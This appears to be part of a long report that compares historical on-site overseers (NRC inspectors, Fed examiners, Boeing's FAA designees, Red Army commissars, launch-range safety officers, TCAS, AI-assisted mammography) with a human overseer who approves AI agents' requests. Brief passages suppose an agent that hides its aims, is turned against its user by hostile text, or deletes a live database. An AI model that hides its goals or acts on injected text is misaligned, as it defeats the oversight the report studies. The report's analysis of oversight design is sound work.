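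The NRC argues that plants have performed well for years and that some inspections duplicated each other. Inspectors following the five procedures had found few problems. This may mean the inspections were a waste of time, as checks on an AI agent can be when almost every request is harmless. But plants may also have kept those areas in good order because they knew an inspector would look at them. The only way to tell is to watch the plants after the inspections stop, and a serious fault could take years to appear.

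According to the NRC, the residents' work will allow some inspections by visiting regional teams to become smaller and less frequent. These visitors have no friends at the plant and can notice when a resident has become used to something odd. With fewer of them, oversight also becomes less independent, because the agency relies more on the judgement of the two residents, who know the plant's staff best.

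The plants are also taking over part of the work. Nuclear plants test their guards with mock attacks, which the NRC has led until now. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the plants will lead these drills while the NRC observes. The NRC (2026) says its new approach to security inspections needs about half the previous resources. An observer can still criticise a drill for being too easy, but whoever plans the drill decides how hard it is.

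### Examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also posts examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, why its supervisors hadn't done more to prevent it. According to Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim reported in 2009 that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that layers of vetting and a search for consensus weakened their findings. Some staff thought that supervisors were too deferential to banks, and one described his experience as "regulatory capture".

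Beim's report blames both examiners' deference to banks and their fear of annoying their bosses. Deference fits the usual picture of an overseer who has become too friendly, but an examiner who never speaks up for fear of annoying a boss may not be friendly with the bank at all. Moving that examiner to another bank wouldn't help much, because the same bosses would still read the findings.

Carmen Segarra's case illustrates both problems. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to them. Segarra says her superiors pressed her to change her conclusion, and the Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public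 in September 2014.

In one recording, Fed staff discuss a Goldman deal that a senior examiner considered legal but shady. An employee suggests telling Goldman that the Fed's questions aren't necessarily a criticism, so as not to discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. The worry is reasonable, since a bank that expects trouble after every disclosure will disclose as little as it legally can. But if the examiners never cause trouble, the information is of no use to them. The overseer in the software company has the same dilemma when the engineer mentions a broken backup.

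The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said that it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit before trial, without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. The Federal Reserve Board also announced a review of whether dissenting views reached its senior decision-makers. In testimony to a Senate committee that November, Hockett (2014) described the recordings as revealing possible shortcomings in carrying out reforms like those Beim had recommended. The advocacy group Better Markets was harsher, writing in *Here's an Idea* that the recordings show a management that had "lost track of its priorities".

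Segarra chose what to record, and 46 hours of recordings can't fully show how the Fed supervised Goldman. It's also hard to say how much closeness to the bank affected that supervision. Segarra worked inside the bank and still refused to change her finding, perhaps because she was new. Her superiors could reply that she was too new to understand the bank.

Examiners can also share a bank's outlook before they arrive. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) reports that the New York Fed was expanding its supervision staff by about 18% and that many of the new people came from the industry. Their experience was valuable, but the memorandum warns that they can need time to develop a supervisor's perspective.

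Others leave for the industry. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank may not want to offend it, although a bank might also prefer to hire the examiner who found its hardest problems. Agencies can partly address this by rechecking an examiner's recent work when they accept such a job. Mondaq's *GAO Recommends Enhancements to FDIC Risk Supervision* describes a review by Congress's auditors of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many banks. The auditors found that the agency had no process for deciding when to recheck the papers of departing examiners whom banks had hired.

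### When the company employs its own overseers

The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some Boeing employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. They understand the aircraft far better than most outsiders could, and they hear about problems early. But Boeing pays and promotes them and, since 2009, has also chosen them. Their jobs and their colleagues' bonuses depend on sales of the aircraft they assess.

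In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House transportation committee's report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes several occasions when Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a problem and didn't tell the agency. It also cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the safety representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. People don't always give in to pressure, but a company should worry if that many of them feel it.

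For several years after the crashes, FAA inspectors issued the final certificate for each new 737 MAX themselves. Boeing lost real power, because it can't deliver an aircraft without one. However, the certificate mainly confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Taking back the last check is quick and visible, but an inspector at the end of the production line wouldn't normally have caught a fault designed into every 737 MAX years earlier.

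Congress dealt more directly with the earlier decisions. A law passed in 2020 gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing selects for this work and prohibited managers from interfering with them, but Boeing still pays them. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers at Boeing's request.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

None of these cases shows whether overseers would have behaved differently if somebody else had chosen or paid them. The best evidence so far comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factory normally picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose a customer.

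Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change how about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, were audited. For two years, those factories couldn't pick their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some factories soon after the audit, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

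Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had made up or adjusted the numbers. Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This change is modest next to the improvement in honesty, but it's impressive that pollution fell at all, because the auditors had no power to stop anything and the regulator still had to act on their reports.

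This is much stronger evidence than the study of supplier factories, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But they all got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the central pool, the random assignment, the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. A company that copied only the central pool might see a smaller effect, especially if the overseen team could still ask for a different overseer.

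The NRC's resident inspectors already have part of this arrangement. The agency has to recover as much of its budget as practicable through fees from the companies it regulates, so the industry largely pays for its own inspectors. But a plant can't choose its inspector or withhold the fee because it dislikes a finding. The important question seems to be whether a particular payer can punish a particular overseer, and it also applies to AI companies that pay their own embedded evaluators.

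Repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to copy. In the software company, a second reviewer from another department could recheck a random tenth of the overseer's 50 daily decisions. At 6 minutes each, this would take half an hour a day. If the overseer approves one harmful request a week as a favour, the reviewer will find one about every ten weeks. Even at that rate, the checks can discourage favours, because the overseer doesn't know which approvals the reviewer will pick. They also make it easier to refuse a friend, since "someone may check this" is much easier to say than "I don't trust you".

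### What happens when supervisors move away

An overseer can also be too far away. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied banks that came under more distant supervision after a US bank regulator closed some of its local offices. These banks then borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same place at the same time.

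If capture had been the main problem with local supervision, the move should have made the banks safer, or at least no riskier. Instead, the supervisors seem to have lost something useful, probably the information they got from visiting often and knowing people. The regulator didn't choose at random which offices to close, so some other difference between the banks may explain part of the result. Comparing the affected banks with similar local banks makes this less likely, but can't rule it out.

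The result suggests that local supervisors' knowledge was worth more than any leniency that came with it, though they may still have been captured to some degree. The balance could differ where the people being overseen have more influence over the overseer, as at Boeing. Shared danger can have the same effect as shared pay, as it could for Soviet commissars, who would suffer the same defeat as the commanders beside them.

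For the software company, the evidence favours keeping the overseer among the engineers and changing who controls their career:

| Change | What the company could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay and review the overseer from outside the engineering department | A randomised experiment, but only together with assignment and rechecks; a correlation in factory audits |
| Assignment | Stop engineers from choosing or rejecting their overseer | The same experiment, again as part of the package |
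| Rotation | Move the overseer to another team every few years | A correlation in factory audits; no experiment |
| Distance | Move the overseer to another building | Closed bank offices suggest that this can do harm; no experiment |

Paying the overseer from another department costs almost nothing, but it won't achieve much if the head of that department also wants a quick release. Someone who doesn't gain from fast approvals should therefore review the overseer's performance. Rotating overseers is more of a gamble, because two years may be enough time both to learn a database and to become fond of the people who run it. Bringing in an outsider for an occasional week would keep most of the local knowledge and is probably worth trying first.

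These remedies all come from people overseeing people, and rotation may work less well with AI agents. An overseer who moves to another team leaves the old engineers behind, but the new team may use the same agent, whose style the overseer is already used to and inclined to trust. Moving to another building wouldn't help, since the agent's requests would look the same there. An overseer who uses that agent to summarise requests or write reports depends on it much as a resident inspector depends on the plant's engineers for explanations. The company could give the overseer a different system for their own work, though one with similar training might make some of the same mistakes.

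## The Red Army's commissars, 1918 to 1942

The veto that the Bolsheviks gave to the Red Army's political commissars is among the best documented of any held by on-site overseers. A commissar was a trusted revolutionary who worked beside a military commander and countersigned his orders. Between 1918 and 1942 the Soviet leadership granted commissars this power three times and withdrew it three times. Most of these changes came with a published decree, so we can compare the reasons the leaders gave with what they did next.

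### Officers the Bolsheviks needed and distrusted

In early 1918 the Bolsheviks needed an army, but very few of their supporters knew how to run one. The people with that knowledge had been officers under the Tsar. Leon Trotsky, in effect the war minister, argued in *Trotsky on Labor, Discipline, Order* that the Bolsheviks should regard the old state as an instrument of class oppression but still take from it the skilled people they needed. For him this meant recruiting former officers and generals, whom the Bolsheviks called military specialists. He said each of the army's leading bodies by then had one specialist and two commissars.

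Thousands of former officers joined the Red Army in early 1918, many of them to defend Russia against Germany rather than to help the Bolsheviks. Pygmy Wars' *Commanders in the Red Army* cites the historian Kavtaradze's estimate that specialists made up 82% of army commanders and 70% of divisional commanders during the civil war. Pygmy Wars is a military-history hobby site and a weak source for exact percentages, but the Red Army clearly couldn't have managed without these men.

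Trotsky (1918), in *To the Commissars and the Military Specialists*, named four former officers of the old army who had volunteered for the Red forces and then gone over to the foreign invaders, and he complained that the treason of a few had spread distrust. Trotsky (1918), in *Order by the People's Commissar for Military Affairs*, called the members of the old officer corps who were working conscientiously for the new army an "insignificant minority".

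### What a commissar could block

*Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (Trotsky, 1918) contains the order of 6 April that set out the commissar's powers. Commissars took part in all the commander's work, received the same reports and dispatches, and countersigned orders. Orders from a Military Council, which included both commanders and commissars, were valid only if at least one commissar signed along with the military members, so the commissars could block an order by not signing it.

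When a commissar signed an operational order, such as an order to attack, he vouched only that the commander had military reasons for it and wasn't trying to help the revolution's enemies. He could countermand the order only if he had grounds to suspect counterrevolutionary motives. If he thought a military instruction was bad, he had to let it stand and report his dissatisfaction to the Military Council above him. The commander alone answered for whether the operation succeeded.

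Suppose a former Tsarist colonel orders his regiment to leave a town and retreat across a river. A commissar who thinks the regiment could hold the town can only advise, so he signs the order and sends a complaint to his superiors. If he has reason to believe the colonel has agreed to hand the town to the enemy, he can veto the order. But the written order is the same in both cases, and the commissar usually knows less about tactics than the colonel. He has to rely on other clues, such as whom the colonel meets and what he says over dinner, which he can observe only because he lives with the regiment. The rule also gives a commissar who merely dislikes a plan a reason to call it treason.

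The commissar acted as a check on the commander before signing an order, but once he had signed it, he had to make sure that the troops carried it out to the letter. He faced dismissal and prosecution if he knowingly let them disobey. The state treated any interference with his work as an extremely serious crime. Connolly (1981), in *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command*, adds that commissars could arrest commanders for actions they considered counterrevolutionary.

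### Three withdrawals and two restorations

The alternative to this system was single command, in which one officer makes the decisions for a unit and answers for all of them. The leadership switched between the two systems five times:

| Date | Change | Reason the leadership gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1925–1931 | Single command, introduced unit by unit | One person should be responsible for each task, a principle Lenin had set out in 1920 |
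| 10 May 1937 | Commissars restored | The army had more equipment, and soldiers had growing cultural and political needs |
| 12 August 1940 | Commissars replaced by deputies for political affairs | Commissars had done their basic job, and commanders had become much stronger |
| 16 July 1941 | Commissars restored | War had widened political work and made commanders' jobs harder |
| 9 October 1942 | Commissars replaced by deputies again | The old distrust had no basis any more, and commissars could hold back the running of the army |

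The first withdrawal of the commissars' veto was the most careful. Mikhail Frunze, Trotsky's successor, introduced single command in 1925, but each unit received it only when the leadership judged its commander politically reliable. According to Connolly, more than 75% of corps commanders already belonged to the Communist Party by then, as did almost half of the commanders of companies, regiments and divisions. Every unit had single command by 1931. Political assistants stayed with the commanders but countersigned only orders on party matters.

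In 1937 the leadership brought the full countersignature back. Bruz (2025), in *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians*, describes a statute of 15 August that year under which the commander and the commissar both signed every order in a unit, though it was issued in the commander's name. They also wrote officers' appraisals together and jointly proposed promotions and removals. Kliment Voroshilov, the defence minister, gave the official explanation, which concerned equipment and culture. Western historians whom Bruz surveys link the change to Stalin's distrust of his officers and to the purge of the army that was about to begin. Soviet historians in the 1940s praised commissars for exposing traitors, but by the end of the 1950s they described them as victims of the purge.

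Western figures that Bruz quotes count all 17 army commissars, 25 of 28 corps commissars and 34 of 36 brigade commissars among the victims of the purge. The decree had restored the commissars' formal authority much faster than their real authority. The new commissars were slow to use their power, perhaps partly because so many commissars had been purged. In April 1938, eleven months after the restoration, the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* complained that many of them were still passive spectators of the specialists' work, or appendages of the commander. Bruz suggests that some may not have understood what the leadership wanted.

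*Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), a decree by the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which legislated between sessions of the Soviet parliament, ended this second period. It made the commander the "absolute director of troops" and also responsible for political work. The leadership reversed the decision eleven months later, 24 days after Germany invaded.

In the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), the commissar was fully responsible, "equally with the commander", for all the unit's military tasks. He also had to help a commander who fought honourably, strengthen that commander's authority, and exercise "rigid control" over how the unit carried out the high command's orders. The CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) notes that during the war the senior political officer at each level had to countersign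 all written combat orders before they took effect.

The commissar Trotsky had described vouched for the commander's motives and was not responsible for winning the battle, but the commissar of 1941 shared responsibility for the result. He therefore had his own reason to want orders to go out quickly. Sharing responsibility in this way makes an overseer a less independent check, though it may make him a better colleague.

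### Why the leadership kept changing its mind

The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), the decree that finally abolished the commissars, traces the system to "a certain distrust" of commanders during the civil war, when the army had taken in old specialists who doubted that Soviet rule would last. It says the army had since trained new commanders who had proved their devotion in battle, so the reason for having commissars had "completely fallen away".

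This is a reasonable account of 1918, but it doesn't explain why the leadership restored commissars in 1937 and 1941. By 1941 the Red Army had been training its own officers for two decades, and the Presidium had announced eleven months earlier that these officers had become much stronger. The 1941 decree presents commissars as help for overworked commanders and doesn't mention distrust. In 1942 the leadership admitted the distrust but attributed it only to the distant past.

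Growing trust in commanders accounts well for the years from 1925 to 1931, when single command spread along with party membership and the leadership assessed commanders one by one. It may also account for part of the decision in 1942, after commanders had shown under fire for more than a year whether they would fight. But if trust had only grown, the commissars' power should have faded once and not returned. Trust can explain the restorations only if it also fell, and the leadership did not admit in the decrees that it had.

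Another explanation is that sharing command made the army slow. An officer under attack may have no time to find his commissar, explain a counterattack and wait for a signature. The CIA describes a long-standing Soviet dislike of shared leadership at the lower levels of the military. The 1940 decree also came five months after a war with Finland in which the Red Army had performed badly. However, that decree doesn't mention Finland, and the 1942 decree says only that commissars "can become a drag" on running the troops. Neither decree gives an example of an order that came too late.

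The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The leadership used commissars throughout the civil war and brought them back in July 1941, when the army was retreating and had the least time to spare. That would have been a strange moment to add a signature if delay had been the main concern. The leaders may have underestimated the delay or thought it acceptable. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army; professional autonomy versus political integration* (1966), a summary of research on a later period, reports that party leaders knew their controls harmed morale and efficiency and accepted the harm to keep detailed control.

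Fear of disloyalty best fits the restorations of the commissars. Specialists were defecting in 1918. In early 1937 Stalin told the party's leaders that the class struggle would become sharper as socialism advanced, and the purge of the army followed. Connolly writes that some Ukrainians welcomed the invading Germans as liberators in the summer of 1941. In each case there is evidence of fear besides the commissars' return itself, so the argument is not circular.

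But fear doesn't fully explain October 1942 either. The battle of Stalingrad was under way and the country was still in great danger. Fear could explain the change only if the leadership had come to fear treason less while still fearing defeat. This is possible, since its officers had already had many chances to surrender or change sides.

The army's need for officers was also a more practical reason for the change. TIME's *World Battlefronts No More Commissars*, published the week after the decree, reported that the change would supply thousands of officers to replace the many who had died that summer. The decree orders the army to move more of its best-prepared commissars into command posts. By 1942 a commissar with a year's experience at the front had become a potential regimental commander, so using him to countersign someone else's orders deprived the army of an officer it could have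 put in command.

No single explanation covers all five changes. Rising trust was probably the main reason the first period ended, and fear was the main reason the commissars came back. In 1942 there were several reasons to end their authority: the officers had proved themselves, the army needed more of them, and the leadership wanted faster decisions. The surviving texts can't show how much each reason mattered to Stalin.

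### What the deputies could still do

After October 1942 the deputy for political affairs, or zampolit, was the commander's subordinate and had no veto over his orders. According to the CIA, the regimental commander signed even the daily orders for political training. The deputy organised that training, supported discipline and looked after morale. Connolly reports that in many units the deputy spent a disproportionate amount of time advising young soldiers about hygiene and drinking.

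The political officer still had considerable influence, because he assessed whether the commander was politically active and reliable, and a commander needed a good assessment to be promoted. He also answered to more senior political officers, so the party could hear about a unit from someone other than its commander. The KGB, the security service, had its own separate reporting line. At higher levels, a council that included the chief political officer and a local party secretary considered important matters, and any member who disagreed with a decision could report it to the level above.

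The party also kept a list of posts that nobody could fill without its approval, probably including the command of every military district and fleet. It therefore still had a veto over appointments after giving up its veto over orders. A commander could now order an attack without a second signature, but he knew that his deputy would later help decide whether he was promoted.

The party could also discipline an officer without blocking any of his orders. *A General and the Apparatchiks* (Kolkowicz, 1966) describes how the party tried Major General Rogatiuk for "uncommunist" behaviour in a ritual designed to humiliate him. The story appeared in the Soviet Union as a warning to other officers.

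These methods suit an organisation that wants fast decisions and can tolerate some bad ones. A threat to a commander's career may discourage him from giving a doubtful order, but it can't stop an order he has already decided to give. For example, the prospect of a poor appraisal won't stop a commander who is about to defect with his regiment.

### Whether commissars and commanders were opponents

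Roman Kolkowicz and Timothy Colton, two American political scientists, disagreed about whether political officers were a check on commanders. In *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party: Institutions in Conflict* (1966), Kolkowicz saw an officer corps that wanted professional independence and a party that used its political officers to prevent it. He expected the officer corps to demand more influence as weapons became more complex and its members became harder to replace.

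Colton (1979), in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, argued that political officers had mostly been the commanders' allies. In his view, the party's organs inside the army had few features of an effective means of control, and relations between the party and the army were stable because their interests overlapped. Bruz cites Colton's conclusion that some commissars helped the purge of the late 1930s, some hindered it, and most tried to survive it. Political officers were among those purged.

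The Soviet army had never seized power, which Kolkowicz took as evidence that the party's controls worked and Colton took as evidence that officers had little reason to rebel. A well-controlled army and a contented one can behave in the same way, and judging an overseer by approval rate presents a similar problem.

William Odom, another American scholar, rejected both views and described the army as an administrative arm of the party. In *The Party in Uniform*, Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982) think the three accounts are complementary, because each focuses on a different part of the relationship. Almost every senior officer was also a party member, so a serious dispute between soldiers and politicians became a dispute within the party. Officers and party leaders rarely disagreed about ideology, but they bargained over ordinary policy, and in a crisis rival party factions looked for military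 support.

The two views are also easier to reconcile if they describe different periods. Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, finds that the relationship became less confrontational as Soviet officers absorbed the regime's values. On this reading, Kolkowicz's account better fits the early 1920s, when many commanders had served the Tsar, and Colton's fits the decades after 1942, when commander and commissar had grown up under the same system and needed each other's good opinion for promotion. The 1938 complaint about passive commissars suggests that Colton's pattern had begun before the veto finally disappeared.

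If Colton is right, the party lost less through the abolition of 1942 than it seems to have. A commissar who shared the commander's training, ambitions and responsibility for the battle would rarely have refused to countersign an order. The leadership created some of this shared interest itself when it made commissars equally responsible for military success, whereas the capture of inspectors usually looks like a slow failure of character.

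### China and Russia since then

The Chinese army has had political commissars since 1929, and they have kept more authority than Soviet commissars did. *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013) reports that each regiment or larger unit has both a commander and a commissar. The commissar is usually secretary of the unit's party committee and the commander is deputy secretary, but a commander who used to be a political officer may become secretary instead.

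A Chinese commissar helps the party committee reach a decision and then helps carry it out, whereas a Soviet commissar under Trotsky's countersignature system mainly approved or refused the commander's choice. The Chinese commissar can therefore argue for a better plan as well as object to a bad one. Many Chinese commissars also start in command posts and keep gaining operational experience on party committees, so they may understand military plans better than the revolutionaries of 1918 did. But a commissar who helped make a decision is poorly placed to check it independently.

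The Chinese case shows that dual authority can last for generations when the ruling party still wants it. It shows less about how well the system works under pressure, because China hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Taiwan's army once had powerful political officers too, but they began to lose influence after martial law ended in 1987. Allen and colleagues report that they may no longer interfere in operations.

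Russia abolished political officers after the Soviet Union collapsed and began to bring them back in 2018. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* reports that the staff of the army's political bodies has more than tripled in recent years. So far the political officers can't overrule commanders as the early commissars could, and their official purpose is education, motivation and discipline.

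The general in charge of them, Viktor Goremykin, called them commanders' "right hand" in May 2026 and said they often take command in critical situations. Eurasia Daily Monitor reads this as a sign that their power is growing and that the Kremlin doubts its officers' loyalty. That may be true, but a deputy who takes over after his commander dies isn't exercising a veto. It would be stronger evidence if commanders again needed a second signature.

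### How far the likeness to AI agents goes

Management in the software company corresponds to the Soviet leadership. The Red Army's history suggests that whether human overseers keep their veto may depend more on management's fears than on the agents' behaviour. Management could bring back approval requests within a day of a bad incident, then drop them again after a quiet year. It could reduce the influence of fear by writing down, while nothing is going wrong, what evidence would justify either step.

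It also seems easier to restore a veto if the overseer never left. After 1940 the Red Army still had political deputies in its units, so in 1941 it could give new powers to people who already knew the commanders. A company that stops requiring approval for routine deletions could similarly keep the overseer with the engineers as an adviser. But the passivity of the commissars in 1938 suggests that someone who has spent years as an assistant may not start refusing things when a new rule allows it. Such an overseer would need practice, and visible support from management the first few times they refuse something.

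Trotsky's division of responsibility is also worth copying. The commander answered for the battle, and the commissar answered only for what he had vouched for. An overseer judged on whether releases ship on time would be in the position of the commissars of 1941, who shared responsibility for the battle.

Commissars mainly judged loyalty, but much of the danger from AI agents comes from mistakes. An agent might, for example, delete a live database after mistaking it for the test one. Under Trotsky's rules, the overseer could only let the deletion go ahead and complain to a manager after the records were gone. A veto over agents therefore has to cover bad plans as well as bad motives, and judging plans requires far more technical knowledge than most commissars had.

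The comparison is closer for an agent that hides its aims, or one that hostile text has turned against its user. Even then, the overseer lacks most of the clues a commissar had. A commissar ate and slept near the officer he watched, and could learn about his family, past and friends. An overseer has the agent's logs and the agent's own explanations, which may be unreliable. But a company can test an agent in the same situation a thousand times, which a commissar could not do with an officer.

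Trust in human officers also grows differently from trust in AI agents. The Soviet leadership had about twenty years to replace the old specialists with officers it had trained itself, who could join the party, hope for promotion and fear prosecution. A company may replace its agent every few months, and a good record with one version is weaker evidence about the next. The specialists who changed sides in 1918 also did so as individuals. If a thousand copies of one agent share a fault, they may all make the same harmful request on the same day, so a thousand clean records could be little better evidence than one.

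The number of decisions is different too. A commander couldn't produce orders faster than his commissar could read them, because both worked at human speed, but the software company's agents can easily make decisions faster than their overseer can review them.

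## Vetoes withdrawn because the machine did better

The Soviet leadership gave up the commissars' veto partly because it had come to trust its officers. The software company might instead give up its overseer's veto because a machine checks the requests better. Its managers would have to decide what evidence of this they need before giving up the veto. Rocket ranges, aviation regulators and Swedish breast clinics have all transferred some authority from people to machines, based on very different evidence.

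### The officer who could destroy a rocket

A rocket that strays off course can hit a town, so rockets carry a flight termination system, typically explosives that break up the rocket in the air. At American launch ranges, an officer on the ground used to watch the tracking data and send the destroy command if the rocket strayed. The officer had stop authority, since the rocket was already flying.

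The officer worked for the range, not for the people who wanted the launch to succeed. In the organisation chart that SpaceX gives its customers, the launch director belongs to SpaceX and the flight control officer belongs to the range. Other people also set the officer's rules. Under an instruction from Space Systems Command (2022), which runs the military's ranges in Florida and California, a range's safety office develops the rules for a mission and the range's commander approves them.

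However, a person takes time to read a screen and react. Removing the officer saves an estimated 3 to 5 seconds, according to a presentation on the website of UNOOSA, the UN's space office. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres a second covers 6 to 10 kilometres in that time. The old rules therefore had to include a wide safety margin, and an officer might have had to destroy a rocket that could still have stayed within safe limits.

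By 2007 NASA was developing a replacement. *Autonomous Flight Safety System (AFSS)* (Simpson, Bull and Zoerner, 2007) describes computers on the rocket that work out its position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, then apply rules written by the range's safety authorities. After test flights, the system flew on several launches as a backup to the existing one, in what Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* calls a "shadow" mode. According to DSIAC, a US defence information service, it first served as the primary system on 19 February 2017, when SpaceX launched a cargo mission from Florida. Both ranges later told launch companies to switch to automatic systems by 1 October 2025, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*.

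The military required the new system to be as safe as the old one. In Gifford's *New automated system ensures launch safety*, the safety chief at the California range says that extensive testing had shown "an equivalent level of safety" and that no single fault could disable the system. He said this before the system was first used there. The military also had other reasons to want it. A general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* estimated that each launch would need about 5 range systems instead of 16.

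Shadow flights alone couldn't have established that standard. Most rockets stay on course, so a few normal launches mainly show that the computer won't destroy a healthy rocket. Engineers have to feed the computer simulated failures to find out whether it would destroy a stray rocket. The Californian range now gives launch companies a set of test cases for checking the data they load for each mission.

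Once a rocket with the automatic system has lifted off, nobody on the ground can order its destruction. People still write and approve the rules, and the safety office still checks on launch day whether it is safe to launch. The safety device is separate from the guidance computer and has some sensors of its own, so the rocket isn't simply checking itself. For the software company, the nearest equivalent would be a separate automatic checker, while letting the agent run without any check would be more like removing the explosives from the rocket.

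### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. Air traffic controllers normally decide how high each aircraft flies. For years, international rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when their instructions conflicted.

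On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the Tupolev's system told its crew to climb at almost the same time as a Swiss controller told them to descend. The controller repeated his instruction 14 seconds later, and the crew followed it. The Boeing's crew were also descending, as their own system had told them to. About half a minute later the aircraft collided. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 people aboard the Tupolev and 2 aboard the Boeing, all of whom died.

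The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed its on-board system. Either the controller or the on-board systems could probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The on-board systems coordinate, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". The controller planned for the Tupolev to pass underneath while the Boeing stayed level. By AIN's figures, the aircraft met about 600 feet below the Boeing's original height, so his plan might have worked too, though with less room than the rules required.

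The final German report blamed several parties. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Swiss air traffic service accepted that it hadn't run its controller training and safety management properly. But better training alone wouldn't prevent conflicting instructions, because even a good controller may contradict the on-board system if they can't see what it has told a crew. In a passage that FlightGlobal quotes, the German investigators reasoned that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if this means departing from the controller's.

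American rules already gave the system's instruction precedence over the controller's, according to the pilot James Albright on his aviation site. The UN's aviation agency adopted the same rule internationally in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's blog post *Überlingen*. The pilots still fly the aircraft, and the controller loses authority over its height only until the danger has passed.

Regulators based the case for this change on two incidents and a strong argument, not on a large count of machine and human errors. The incidents were one collision and a very similar near-collision over Japan in January 2001, between two aircraft carrying 677 people in total. The argument was that both crews had to obey the same source, and only the on-board systems could coordinate with each other within seconds.

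A company with both an overseer and an automatic checker usually has an easier problem, because if either can block a deletion, the records stay when the two disagree. But doing nothing may be dangerous when an agent is defending a network during an attack, and opposite orders from the overseer and the checker could do more damage than orders from either alone. The company would need to decide beforehand whether the agent should follow the overseer or the checker.

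### Two radiologists for each scan

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, according to an earlier estimate cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. But double reading takes a lot of work, and breast radiologists are scarce.

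The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or higher, and radiologists could turn these marks on after a first look. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

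The researchers set a safety limit in advance. They expected double reading to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and they could stop the trial if the AI group's rate was as low as 3 per 1,000 after the first 80,000 women. It turned out to be 6.1, so they continued. The full results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, with the cancers found between screenings taken from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

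| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44% because only about 7% of the scans scored 10. Those scans contained most of the cancers. In the early results, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with a score of 10, and about one for every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. A second reader was therefore much more useful for scans that scored 10 than for those that scored 1 to 7.

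Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are an important test because they include the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did. But the interval also includes no difference, so Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is a little too confident.

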